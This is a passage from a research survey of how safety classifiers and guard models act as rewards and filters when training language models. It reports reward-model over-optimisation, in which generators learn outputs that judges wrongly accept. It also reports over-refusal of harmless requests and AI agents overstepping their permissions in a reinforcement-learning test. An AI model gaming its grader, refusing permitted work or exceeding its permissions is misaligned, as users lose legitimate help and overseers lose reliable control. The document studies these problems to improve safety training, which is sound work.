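Here σ² is the variance of one judge's errors and ρ is the average correlation between judges. With no correlation, averaging five judges reduces the variance to a fifth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 60% of σ², and adding more judges can never reduce it below 50%. The developer can't detect a shared error from the judges' scores, because the judges agree when they all make the same mistake. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

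Safety classifiers seem to share many errors. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently accepted, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Adding either classifier would still be useful, because it would catch about half of Jev's confident misses.

Stronger models may not help much with the remainder. The human audit found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently accepted. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one each. The human raters disagreed about these responses, however, so the models' verdicts may be reasonable.

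**Retraining the classifier.** A classifier trained on the base generator's outputs may classify the trained generator's outputs poorly because its training data contained nothing like them. The developer can collect labels for the new outputs, retrain the classifier and continue training the generator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this four times with small models, using a larger reward model to supply the labels. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Pooling the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones.

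*Cooper* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, continuously updated the reward model along with the generator. With a fixed reward model, accuracy fell abruptly from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the rewards jumped to nearly their maximum. With the updated reward model, accuracy did not collapse and ended at 58.05%.

Of the three countermeasures, retraining has the best evidence, because it gives the classifier new information about its own mistakes. It also takes the most work for a safety rule, since there is no answer key and people have to label each new batch. If another model supplies the labels, retraining can't correct the mistakes that model also makes.

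### Training for a filter that will still be there

Many developers also use a classifier to filter the finished product's outputs. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training should take this filter into account. A generator that learns only to avoid rejection may produce many outputs just inside the threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards outputs that the classifier confidently judges either safe or unsafe.

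The argument starts from the costs of mistakes. Let t be the probability that an output is unsafe, u its value to the user, and λ the cost of blocking a safe output. Showing an unsafe output costs 1. The expected value is then

- u − t if the filter shows the output
- −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it

If u is constant, the value falls as t rises towards the threshold and climbs again beyond it. Ball and Haupt turn this into the reward

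R = u + |t − 0.5|

(The first version of the paper prints u − t below 0.5 and u + t above it. Read literally, this would give a plainly unsafe output a whole point more than an equally helpful safe one. The paper calls the reward continuous, which is true only of the form with the absolute value.)

They trained four chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them attempts to get around safety training. Llama Guard 2 supplied t, and a separate reward model supplied u. The chatbots then answered 1,000 new prompts with a filter running, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers for helpfulness (1 to 4) and harmfulness (0 to 3). The table also includes results for a reward without u.

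| Model | Helpfulness: before, full reward, no u | Harmfulness: before, full reward, no u |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26, 1.40 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04, 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66, 2.67 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71, 2.80 | 0.14, 0.03, 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in every case. Helpfulness barely changed, except that the smallest model refused nearly everything when trained without u. Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated all four models trained without u as less harmful, but it rated the 7B and 9B models clearly less helpful than before. The table's small gains in helpfulness are therefore doubtful. The table compares training only with no training, so it can't show whether avoiding the threshold works better than rewarding a low t.

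The reward can favour plainly harmful text because the filter will catch it. If the classifier is certain about all three answers to the question about locked cars, the theft instructions (helpfulness 0.9) earn 1.4, the general advice (0.7) earns 1.2 and the bare refusal (0.1) earns 0.6. The calculation of costs gives a blocked output no value to the user, but the reward still counts its helpfulness. A generator trained this way could be dangerous if someone ran it without the filter.

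Part of Ball and Haupt's answer is an assumption that an unsafe output does no harm if the filter blocks it. They also tested deliberately making unsafe text easier to filter, by rewarding more clearly unsafe answers to prompts that the classifier considered unsafe. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter did not catch everything, and helpfulness fell in all four. With the 14-billion-parameter model, blocked answers rose from 33 to 305. They conclude that this approach backfires. The main reward did not have the same effect.

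That is reassuring about these four models, but the main reward still includes a weaker form of the same incentive. The models were mostly safe to begin with, so the safe side of the threshold was probably easier to reach. A generator that started out less safe might move to the unsafe side instead. The tests also ran with a filter, so the ratings don't measure how the trained generators behave without one.

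Boundary Guidance also relies on the classifier being accurate when it is confident. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that it may not be accurate enough where the stakes are very high. The method would fully reward errors like Jev's 30 confident misses.

Using the same classifier for training and filtering can also let more violations through. In the earlier example, a filter that blocks rejected outputs without trying again lets through violations on 1% of requests before training. After thorough training against the same classifier, it lets through violations on almost 2%, because the generator now produces an output the filter accepts nearly every time. Filtering with a different classifier that shared half of the first one's blind spots would bring the figure back to about 1%.

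## Does a classifier built for one prohibition work for another?

A developer who has built a classifier for injuries may next want to forbid insults or medical advice. The earlier work could help in three ways. The injury classifier might recognise the new content without further training (transfer). The developer might repeat the procedure with new labels (repetition). If the classifier is policy-conditioned, meaning that it reads a written rule along with the text, the developer only has to write a new rule.

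Ziegler and colleagues called the ban on injuries an arbitrary choice, meaning that they could have studied another rule with the same methods. But nothing in the project suggests that the classifier they trained for injuries would have caught insults, and it could not take a rule as input. Redwood's published results concern only injuries, so the team did not test its expectation that the methods would work for another rule.

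Redwood also chose this prohibition because it wanted a rule that non-experts could judge. At the price Redwood gave for labels, labelling its training examples would have cost about $55,000. A ban on wrong medical advice would need doctors to label examples, and they would presumably charge far more. The team would also have had to replace its rules of thumb for finding violent passages.

### A rule learned from labels alone

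Redwood's contractors worked from a written definition of injury, but the classifier was trained only on the examples they labeled. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that conventional safety classifiers are never given the policy either, and have to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

Suppose Redwood had later decided that its rule should protect zombies, which the definition left out. Someone would have had to find the snippets with zombies, relabel them and retrain the classifier, because editing the definition would not have changed the classifier.

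Labels can also fit several rules. In a collection of sword fights, "nobody gets hurt" and "no gory language" might give almost every snippet the same label, and a classifier cannot learn from those labels which rule the developer meant. Developers can narrow the possibilities with contrasting examples, but only for confusions they have thought of. For Qwen3Guard, Qwen paired a request about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

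### Guard models disagree about what is unsafe

Since each guard model learns its rule from its own labels, two guard models can enforce noticeably different rules. The Qwen team compared several on public collections of prompts using the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that break the rule) and recall (the share of violations that the classifier flags). The table gives these scores in percent for two collections, Aegis and a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022.

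| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, strict | 90.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, lenient | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Of the two collections, Aegis and OpenAI's, WildGuard does much better than ShieldGemma on one and much worse on the other. Aegis has stricter labels, so a guard model that matches them flags too much of OpenAI's collection. A developer who picks a guard model by its score on one collection also chooses that collection's policy, perhaps without noticing.

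Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant for disputed cases. To find them, Qwen split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. This made one model more lenient than the other. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and Qwen marked an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. A developer can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (lenient mode).

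The choice of mode matters less for outputs than for prompts, which is mildly good news for someone who wants to constrain outputs. Switching modes changed Qwen3Guard-4B's score by 12 to 15 points on three collections of prompts, but by no more than about 5 points on any of the seven English collections of responses. The Qwen team suspects that some developers block risky prompts, while others let them through and check the answer.

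Qwen's published averages use whichever mode did better on each collection, so they somewhat overstate how well either mode would do alone. A developer with a new rule would need labelled examples to find out which mode fits it, and even the better one might not fit. Qwen3Guard's categories include depictions of violence, a category that overlaps with Redwood's rule but does not match it. A sword fight in which nobody gets hurt is violent but contains no injury. A character's quiet death from illness counts as an injury under Redwood's rule but belongs to none of Qwen's categories.

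### Transfer to unfamiliar categories

Classifiers transfer fairly well between neighbouring kinds of harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a test with WildGuardMix, a dataset covering 14 categories of risk. The developers removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data and tested the classifier on prompts about those topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as a version trained on all the topics. The classifier had presumably learned something about harmful requests in general, although prompts about the removed topics may also share much of their wording with prompts that remained in the training data.

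A classifier that does well on average can still do poorly in some categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares guard models on rules taken from official platform policies and other regulations, and finds that the standard deviation of a model's F1 scores across categories is typically more than ten points. WildGuard, for instance, resisted attacks almost perfectly on practices that the regulations ban outright, but less well on less strictly regulated risks such as bias in insurance.

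A classifier can fail completely when the rule it was trained on changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes image classifiers that were each trained under one of five versions of a policy and tested under all five. After ordinary fine-tuning on the version at one extreme, the classifier labeled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning on the same data gave better results.

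The most informative test is in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which looks at rules that have little to do with harm. For example, a business may want its chatbot never to offer refunds or discuss religion. One of the paper's examples is Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data.

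Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on different data and measured its F1 score on WildGuard's test of familiar harms and on DynaBench. Every training example included a written policy, but the policies for familiar harms varied much less.

| Training data | Familiar harms | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Familiar harms | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
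| Half of each, with twice as many examples for fine-tuning | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on custom rules also made a model much better at judging familiar harms, while training on familiar harms hardly helped with custom rules. The difference seems to come from the variety of rules in training, since a model trained on thousands of them has to read the policy to answer correctly. Even so, the model trained on custom rules scored more than 11 points below the specialist on familiar harms.

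### Rules that a developer can edit

OpenAI tried to reduce the work of building a classifier for each new prohibition. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a chatbot's policy into small yes-or-no propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "complies with the request". A language model grades each proposition, and φ is the probability it gives to "yes". The researchers found that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a long policy with many parts.

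Rules then rank the possible combinations. If the user asks for something harmful, a brief, polite refusal comes first, a judgemental refusal comes lower, and a response with the forbidden content comes last. If the request is harmless, a helpful answer comes first. The reward for reinforcement learning adds the weighted propositions to the score of an ordinary helpfulness model:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

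There are 18 to 23 of these numbers, depending on the kind of response the policy calls for. To find the weights, the team generated four responses of different quality for each prompt. For each pair in which the policy ranks response a above response b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

The loss is zero once a leads by at least one point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 2 points to a harmful answer and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the loss without the propositions is 2.5. If "refuses" has a weight of 1 and "complies" a weight of −2, and the grader is nearly certain about both responses, the harmful answer drops to about 0 and the refusal rises to about 1.5. The refusal then leads by about 1.5 points, so the loss is zero.

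To change the policy, a developer edits the propositions or the ranking, refits the weights and retrains the generator. Refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and only the retraining takes a lot of compute. With human labels, the developer may also have to discard data. In one of the team's experiments, annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. In another, too few of the labelled examples marked a refusal as a bad response to a harmless request, and the resulting chatbot refused every harmless prompt in the test.

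The method needed 518 hand-labelled responses, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions. It also needed a capable model as the grader. A model comparable in size to GPT-4 judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, but one trained with about 0.5% as much computation judged only 74.8% correctly.

Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for their method and 91.7 for training on human feedback. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the finished chatbot avoids unsafe content and how often it avoids refusing harmless requests.

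| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Avoids over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-feedback chatbot lost on F1 score because it refused too much. It was the safest of the three, so a developer who mainly wanted a chatbot never to produce prohibited content would have chosen it. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards produced unsafe content four to 22 times as often as the human-feedback one, depending on the judge. A chatbot with no safety training also scored well on F1, within 1.3 points of the winner.

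None of these figures measures how well the method works for a new prohibition. The closest evidence comes from a reward model that the team had trained on outdated safety data. Adding the rule-based reward made the resulting chatbot safer and reduced its over-refusals by 10%. The team therefore corrected an old policy without relabelling the data.

### A classifier that reasons from the policy

The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a policy and a text as input, reason step by step about whether the text breaks the policy, and give a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule against posts about cheating and use it at once. The models follow an approach OpenAI first used in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts.

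In OpenAI's hardest test, the model receives several policies at once and has to give the right verdict under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI made the larger one scored 32.5%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these scores. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each, though a single wrong verdict is still enough to let a violation through.

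OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Results on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot prompts, are consistent with this. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard (about 120 billion parameters) has an F1 score of 79.3%, compared with 82.8% for Qwen3Guard-4B in its lenient mode. On OpenAI's own moderation set, gpt-oss-safeguard is slightly ahead, with 82.9% against 80.7%. The two companies ran their tests separately, so small differences are not reliable. Still, a model about a thirtieth of the size is at least competitive when its training labels suit the task.

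Reasoning also takes time and computation. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's product launches.

### How the Configurable Safety Reward Model learns to read rules

Jiang and colleagues built their policy-conditioned classifier, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), from Llama-3.1-8B, a general chatbot model. CSRM answers without reasoning first. Its input is a conversation, the response to be judged and a list of categories, each with a guideline about what that category allows.

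The developers varied the list of categories between training examples because the model could ignore a list that never changed. For each conversation, a reasoning model proposed two new categories, one that the response would violate and one that was relevant but that the response would not violate. The training program then dropped some of the original categories at random and sometimes inserted one or both new ones. The label was "unsafe" if the response violated any category on the altered list, and "safe" otherwise.

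A response describing a bloody sword duel is labeled "unsafe" if the original list forbids violence and hate speech. If the program drops the violence category, the label becomes "safe". If it then adds a ban on mentioning swords, the label becomes "unsafe" again. Llama Guard's developers had already dropped categories at random, but that can only change labels from unsafe to safe. Adding categories as well allows changes in both directions.

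The second technique teaches degrees of strictness. A language model divides a category such as violence into kinds of violation and sorts them by severity. It then writes a series of guidelines. The first forbids only the worst kind, the next forbids the worst two, and so on. The rewritten guidelines often don't work as intended, so the developers test each pair. They measure the share of responses rejected by a classifier under the more lenient guideline that it also rejects under the stricter one. They keep the pair only if they are 95% confident that this share is above 95%. This takes at least 59 responses, even if the classifier rejects all of them under both guidelines.

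The test shows that one guideline is at least as strict as the other, but not that it is stricter, so two guidelines that forbid exactly the same things would pass. Two of the developers inspected 100 of the pairs that had passed and agreed with the intended order 85% of the time.

Training combines two losses. One is the cross-entropy loss that Redwood also used. The other compares the model's scores for the same response under two guidelines. If s is the log-odds that the response is safe, this loss is

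−ln σ( s_lenient − s_strict − m ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would teach the model to treat a response as safer under the stricter guideline. With m = 0, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.20 if the response scores 1.5 points higher under the lenient guideline, and rises to 1.70 if it scores 1.5 points lower. A positive margin m would require a minimum gap between the scores. In tests with a smaller model, any margin above zero made the results worse, as expected if some pairs hardly differ in strictness.

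### Results on rules the model had not seen

The developers tested CSRM on two sets of rules kept out of training, DynaBench and CoSApien. CoSApien has 200 prompts for five settings with unusual policies. A game developer, for instance, allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) explains that such policies make a demanding test because they can contradict the categories that a guard model learned in training. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

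| Classifier | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 84.0 | 13.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 85.9 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before CSRM training | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CSRM without altered categories or strictness pairs | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| CSRM with strictness pairs only | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Full CSRM | 94.6 | 75.8 |

Altering the categories helped most, adding 13 points on CoSApien. Training on safety data without either technique made the model worse at DynaBench. The model therefore had much of the ability to apply a written rule before this training, and ordinary safety training weakened that ability.

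CSRM's F1 score of 75.8% on DynaBench is only ten points higher than a classifier would get by flagging every conversation. That classifier would score 65.9%, because about half of the test conversations (267 of 543) contain a violation. CSRM also beats the untrained Llama-3.1-8B by only 2.4 points. Llama Guard 3 scores 13.1% because it flags very few conversations, since its harm categories don't include violations such as offering a refund. The result on CoSApien is stronger, with CSRM almost eight points ahead of the next best classifier, although 200 responses are a small sample.

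The developers also tested how far CSRM relies on the written rule by taking responses that violated exactly one category and changing what the policy said about that category.

| Policy | Responses called unsafe |
|---|---|
| Forbids the category | 84.3% |
| Does not mention the category | 71.8% |
| Explicitly allows the category | 13.5% |

Deleting a prohibition barely changed the verdicts. CSRM still classified content by ordinary standards of safety unless the policy stated that the content was acceptable, a bias that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who lifts a ban should therefore write an explicit permission. If a policy both forbids and allows the same thing, CSRM tends to allow it. It labelled 94.6% of violent responses unsafe under a ban alone, but 31.9% when the policy also contained a permission, so an overlooked exception in a long policy could badly weaken a prohibition.

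### Do policy-reading judges make poor rewards?

Jiang and colleagues built CSRM because they thought existing policy-conditioned judges were unsuitable for reinforcement learning. They argue that a judge that reasons at length gives badly calibrated probabilities, often too similar to distinguish good responses from slightly worse ones. Their measurements on CoSApien give this some support. They scored how well each judge's probabilities ranked unsafe responses above safe ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Three judges that reasoned first scored between 0.88 and 0.91, while Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning scored 0.97. This is likely because once a judge has written out its conclusion, its final word is almost determined, so the probability of that word no longer reflects uncertainty earlier in the reasoning.

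But Jiang and colleagues never used a reasoning judge as a reward. Their reinforcement learning experiments compared CSRM only with Llama Guard 3 and with Llama-3.1-8B, which read the policy but answered without reasoning. In all five settings, generators trained with Llama-3.1-8B as the reward became safer but less helpful than those trained with CSRM. That may be a poor tradeoff for a chatbot, but someone who wants to enforce a prohibition could still use the judge.

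Rule-based rewards are a clearer counterexample. Mu and colleagues gave their grader a written description of the policy and used its probabilities directly as the reward. They avoided flat scores by asking narrow questions and fitting the weight given to each answer, so how a developer uses a judge may matter as much as the judge itself. Qwen3Guard's simple verdicts also worked as a reward in the experiment described earlier, though it applies a fixed policy.

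Liu and colleagues also used reasoning judges as rewards, in an experiment on answer quality. These judges did better than ones that answered at once, until the chatbots learned to deceive them. CSRM might have the same problem, but Jiang and colleagues did not test for it. A more certain drawback is that reasoning judges need a lot of compute, because reinforcement learning requires a verdict on every sample.

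### Longer policies and newer tests

A policy in commercial use may contain dozens of rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called AdaptiveSafety, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. The test covers AI agents that act through software tools, so the classifier has to judge a record of actions. Some examples pair the same actions with different policies. Sending a document to an outside address might violate one policy and be permitted under another, so a classifier has to take the policy into account to get both cases right.

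They trained a classifier, AdaGuard, on similar examples and compared it with others on AdaptiveSafety and DynaBench. About half the examples in each test are violations, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy on DynaBench | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 51.9% | 58.9% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |
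| Jev | 83.6% | 82.4% |

Qwen3Guard was given the policies but still used its own categories, and caught only six of the 267 violations in DynaBench. DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did much better on the test that came with their own training data, even though the test examples were new. DynaGuard scored 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety, where the policies are longer and the texts are records of actions. The two general commercial models were more consistent. A classifier that can read new rules may therefore still depend on the kinds of rules and text it was trained on.

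In this comparison, DynaGuard-8B also had an F1 score of 77.3% on DynaBench, higher than both the 73.1% that Hoover and colleagues measured for it and CSRM's 75.8%. The testing procedure can therefore change a model's score by as much as the leading models' scores differ, so the claim that CSRM has the best result on DynaBench is doubtful.

*UniGuard* (2026) gives similar evidence about the limits of adding policies to the training data. Adding them raised a small guard model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with policies from the same source, but improved it only slightly on DynaBench and a third test.

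Some rules seem hard for any classifier to apply. DynaBench includes rules that require counting, such as one that tells a chatbot to transfer a customer only after the fourth use of the word "representative". It also includes violations that a classifier can detect only by connecting several turns of a conversation. A ban on injuries requires little counting or connecting of turns, so DynaBench scores may understate how well a policy-conditioned classifier would apply it.

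Policy-conditioned classifiers can also help a generator correct itself. Hoover and colleagues used the instructions in IFEval, a test of following precise requests such as length limits, as rules for DynaGuard. When DynaGuard found a violation, it produced an explanation that Ministral-8B, a small chatbot, used to try again. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guard models used in the same way did not improve it.

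These classifiers are still far from catching every violation. AdaGuard-8B missed 18% of the violations in AdaptiveSafety, and Jev missed 28% of those in DynaBench. Redwood's classifiers missed only about 0.1% of injuries on ordinary prompts, but at a threshold so strict that they rejected a quarter of harmless sentences. A policy-conditioned classifier would also miss fewer violations at a stricter threshold, but we can't tell from its scores at the usual threshold how much harmless text it would then reject.

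A developer with a new prohibition could combine the approaches by using a policy-conditioned model to label examples and then training a dedicated classifier on them. Hoover and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4o label their training conversations one rule at a time. People who checked 743 of the harder examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels. That accuracy is enough to teach a model about rules in general. But if the same 7.4% error rate applied to Redwood's random story sentences, of which 2.4% contain an injury, wrong labels would outnumber injuries by about three to one, so people would still have to check many of the labels.

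## Does a generator trained on one constraint obey others?

If Redwood had decided to protect zombies and retrained its classifier, its filter would have enforced the new rule at once, but a generator already trained with the old classifier as its reward would have kept writing scenes in which zombies are injured. The classifier affects such a generator only during training, by changing its weights, so replacing the classifier afterwards doesn't change what the generator writes. A classifier's success on new rules is therefore little evidence that the trained generator will follow them.

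In theory, the reward gives no reason to expect a generator trained on one constraint to obey others. An injury classifier accepts most insults, so filtering out the text it rejects makes insults slightly more likely, along with everything else it accepts. The generator may also replace physical fights with verbal ones. But in practice, training changes weights that the generator uses for all its text, so a behavior learned on one kind of content can spread to another.

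### Categories left out of training

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, measured this spread in Mistral-7B, which they had fine-tuned to be helpful without any safety training. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. For some copies, the harmful requests were of many kinds, while for others they involved only harassment or only illegal acts. The team removed prompts that overlapped with the category it planned to test. The table gives ranges because the team repeated the experiment with four written codes of ethics guiding the safe answers.

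| HarmBench requests | Harmful responses before safety training | After training on one other category | After training on many categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% (harassment) | 7.6–13.8% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% (illegal acts) | 3.0–24.1% |

Training on harassment alone prevented more than half of the harmful answers about chemical and biological agents, but still left two to five times as many as broad training did. One model trained only on harassment gave harmful answers to 1% of harassment requests and 44% of chemical and biological ones. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused more requests of every kind would also have improved.

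*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning test with AI agents that could profit by overstepping their permissions. After safety training on a reporting task, the agent committed no violations on that task in 48 attempts. On a resource-allocation task left out of training, it committed violations in 17 of 62 runs (27.4%), compared with 28 of 62 (45.2%) for an agent trained on the reporting task without the safety feedback. These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the agent's restraint clearly carried over only in part.

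Transfer can also fail when the harm is the same but the task is different. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images and locate things in them. Training the models to refuse harmful questions hardly changed how they responded to harmful requests to locate something. Training on the location requests did carry over to questions, but it also made the models refuse some harmless requests.

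Developers have good reason not to rely on training for one constraint to make a model obey others. *Beyond SFT* (2025) describes a comparison in which only one of several safety datasets consistently made models safer across harm categories, and some of the others made them less safe. Reflection, which develops the Beam models, builds reinforcement-learning tasks for every harm category in its policy. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), these tasks make up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement-learning data.

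### Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones

The same spread is a problem when it extends to requests that no rule forbids. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harm from harmful training prompts but kept the rest of the wording. For example, they changed a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into a request for the legal and secure way to retrieve them.

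Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data lowered the rate to 71%, and to 45% for looser rewrites that shared less with the original prompts. The model had apparently associated refusal with everything in the training prompts, including harmless details such as filing cabinets.

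The remedy was to train on harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. The model refused 96% of school mathematics problems when the harmless data consisted of about 22,000 general examples, but only 1% when it consisted of 248 matched rewrites. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the rewrites, since few developers would accept a model that refused nearly all arithmetic. The rewrites also raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test set.

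A model can also supply its own training examples. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had chatbots rewrite sensitive prompts to bring out a legitimate need, revise their own answers accordingly, and then train on the revised answers. For most model families, this made the answers more helpful without making them less safe. The smallest Mistral model was an exception, as its revised answers were usually worse than the originals even before training.

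A story generator trained on the output of Redwood's classifier would learn to avoid the harmless sentences that the classifier rejected, and perhaps others like them. It has no requests to refuse, but it could come to avoid writing about swords, hospitals and fights.

### Rules supplied at run time

A developer can train the generator to follow a rule given in its prompt, rather than rely on training with one rule to carry over to others. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. An authorised user writes the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation.

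For training, the researchers matched each prompt with four rules, some of which allowed its content and some of which did not, so the best answer to the same request depended on the rule. They gave each response a small penalty for every allowed risk it contained, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for every forbidden risk. From these scores they built 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses, in which the better one never contained a forbidden risk. They fine-tuned the model on the better responses and then used direct preference optimization on the pairs.

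The team left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training to see whether the model could follow rules about them. GPT-4o judged the answers. Each answer gets a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which becomes negative if the answer breaks the rule, and the main score is the average.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Score, familiar categories | Score, new categories | Helpful but forbidden, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
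| Rule in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| Trained to follow rules | 0.408 | 0.293 | 8.0% |
| Trained, and filtering its own answers | 0.368 | 0.274 | 4.0% |

Training improved the score almost as much for new categories (0.20) as for familiar ones (0.23), so the model had learned to apply rules it had not been trained on. But it also gave more forbidden answers than before. The untrained model had committed few violations because it refused much of what the rules allowed. The score can rise even as violations increase, because a helpful violation subtracts only as much as an equally helpful, permitted answer adds. Since permitted answers can offset violations, the score makes the rule a preference, and someone who wanted a constraint would have chosen the untrained model or added a filter.

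Human raters found a similar violation rate on CoSApien, whose five sets of rules were all new to the generator. Of the trained model's answers, 77% were helpful and allowed, and 8% were helpful but forbidden. The model had particular difficulty with requests that were only partly allowed.

A later method puts the rules into temporary weights instead of the prompt. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, trained a second network that reads a set of rules and produces a small set of extra weights that a reasoning model loads. The developer can switch each rule on or off. With every rule on, 97.6% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses were safe, compared with 93.6% when the rules were in its prompt. The tests included new combinations of rules, but every individual rule had appeared in training, so the results do not show that the method works for a new prohibition.

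### Training with a configurable reward

Jiang and colleagues gave the rule to the reward model, CSRM, and not to the generator. In the Mistral-7B experiment described earlier, they trained a separate copy of the generator for each of CoSApien's five rule sets. CoSApien has only 40 prompts per set, so they had another model write more and used 1,024 for each training run. The table shows safety (from 0 to 1) and helpfulness, in that order, after REINFORCE++ training with each model as the source of the safety score.

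| Rule set | Before training | Llama Guard 3 as reward | Llama-3.1-8B as reward | CSRM as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher for Arab and Islamic regions | 0.56, 4.92 | 0.62, 4.46 | 0.92, 3.80 | 0.77, 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.66, 4.86 | 0.78, 4.28 | 0.87, 3.49 | 0.81, 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.53, 4.50 | 0.71, 4.48 | 0.87, 3.59 | 0.80, 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.81, 4.44 | 0.71, 4.48 | 0.93, 3.04 | 0.83, 4.71 |
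| Public prosecutor | 0.81, 4.41 | 0.84, 4.53 | 0.94, 4.12 | 0.85, 4.89 |

With CSRM, safety rose under all five rule sets and helpfulness rose under four. With Llama-3.1-8B, the generator became safer but always less helpful than before training. The Llama Guard results for game development and language learning are identical to three decimal places, so one of them is probably a copying error, and the apparent fall in safety for language learning is unreliable.

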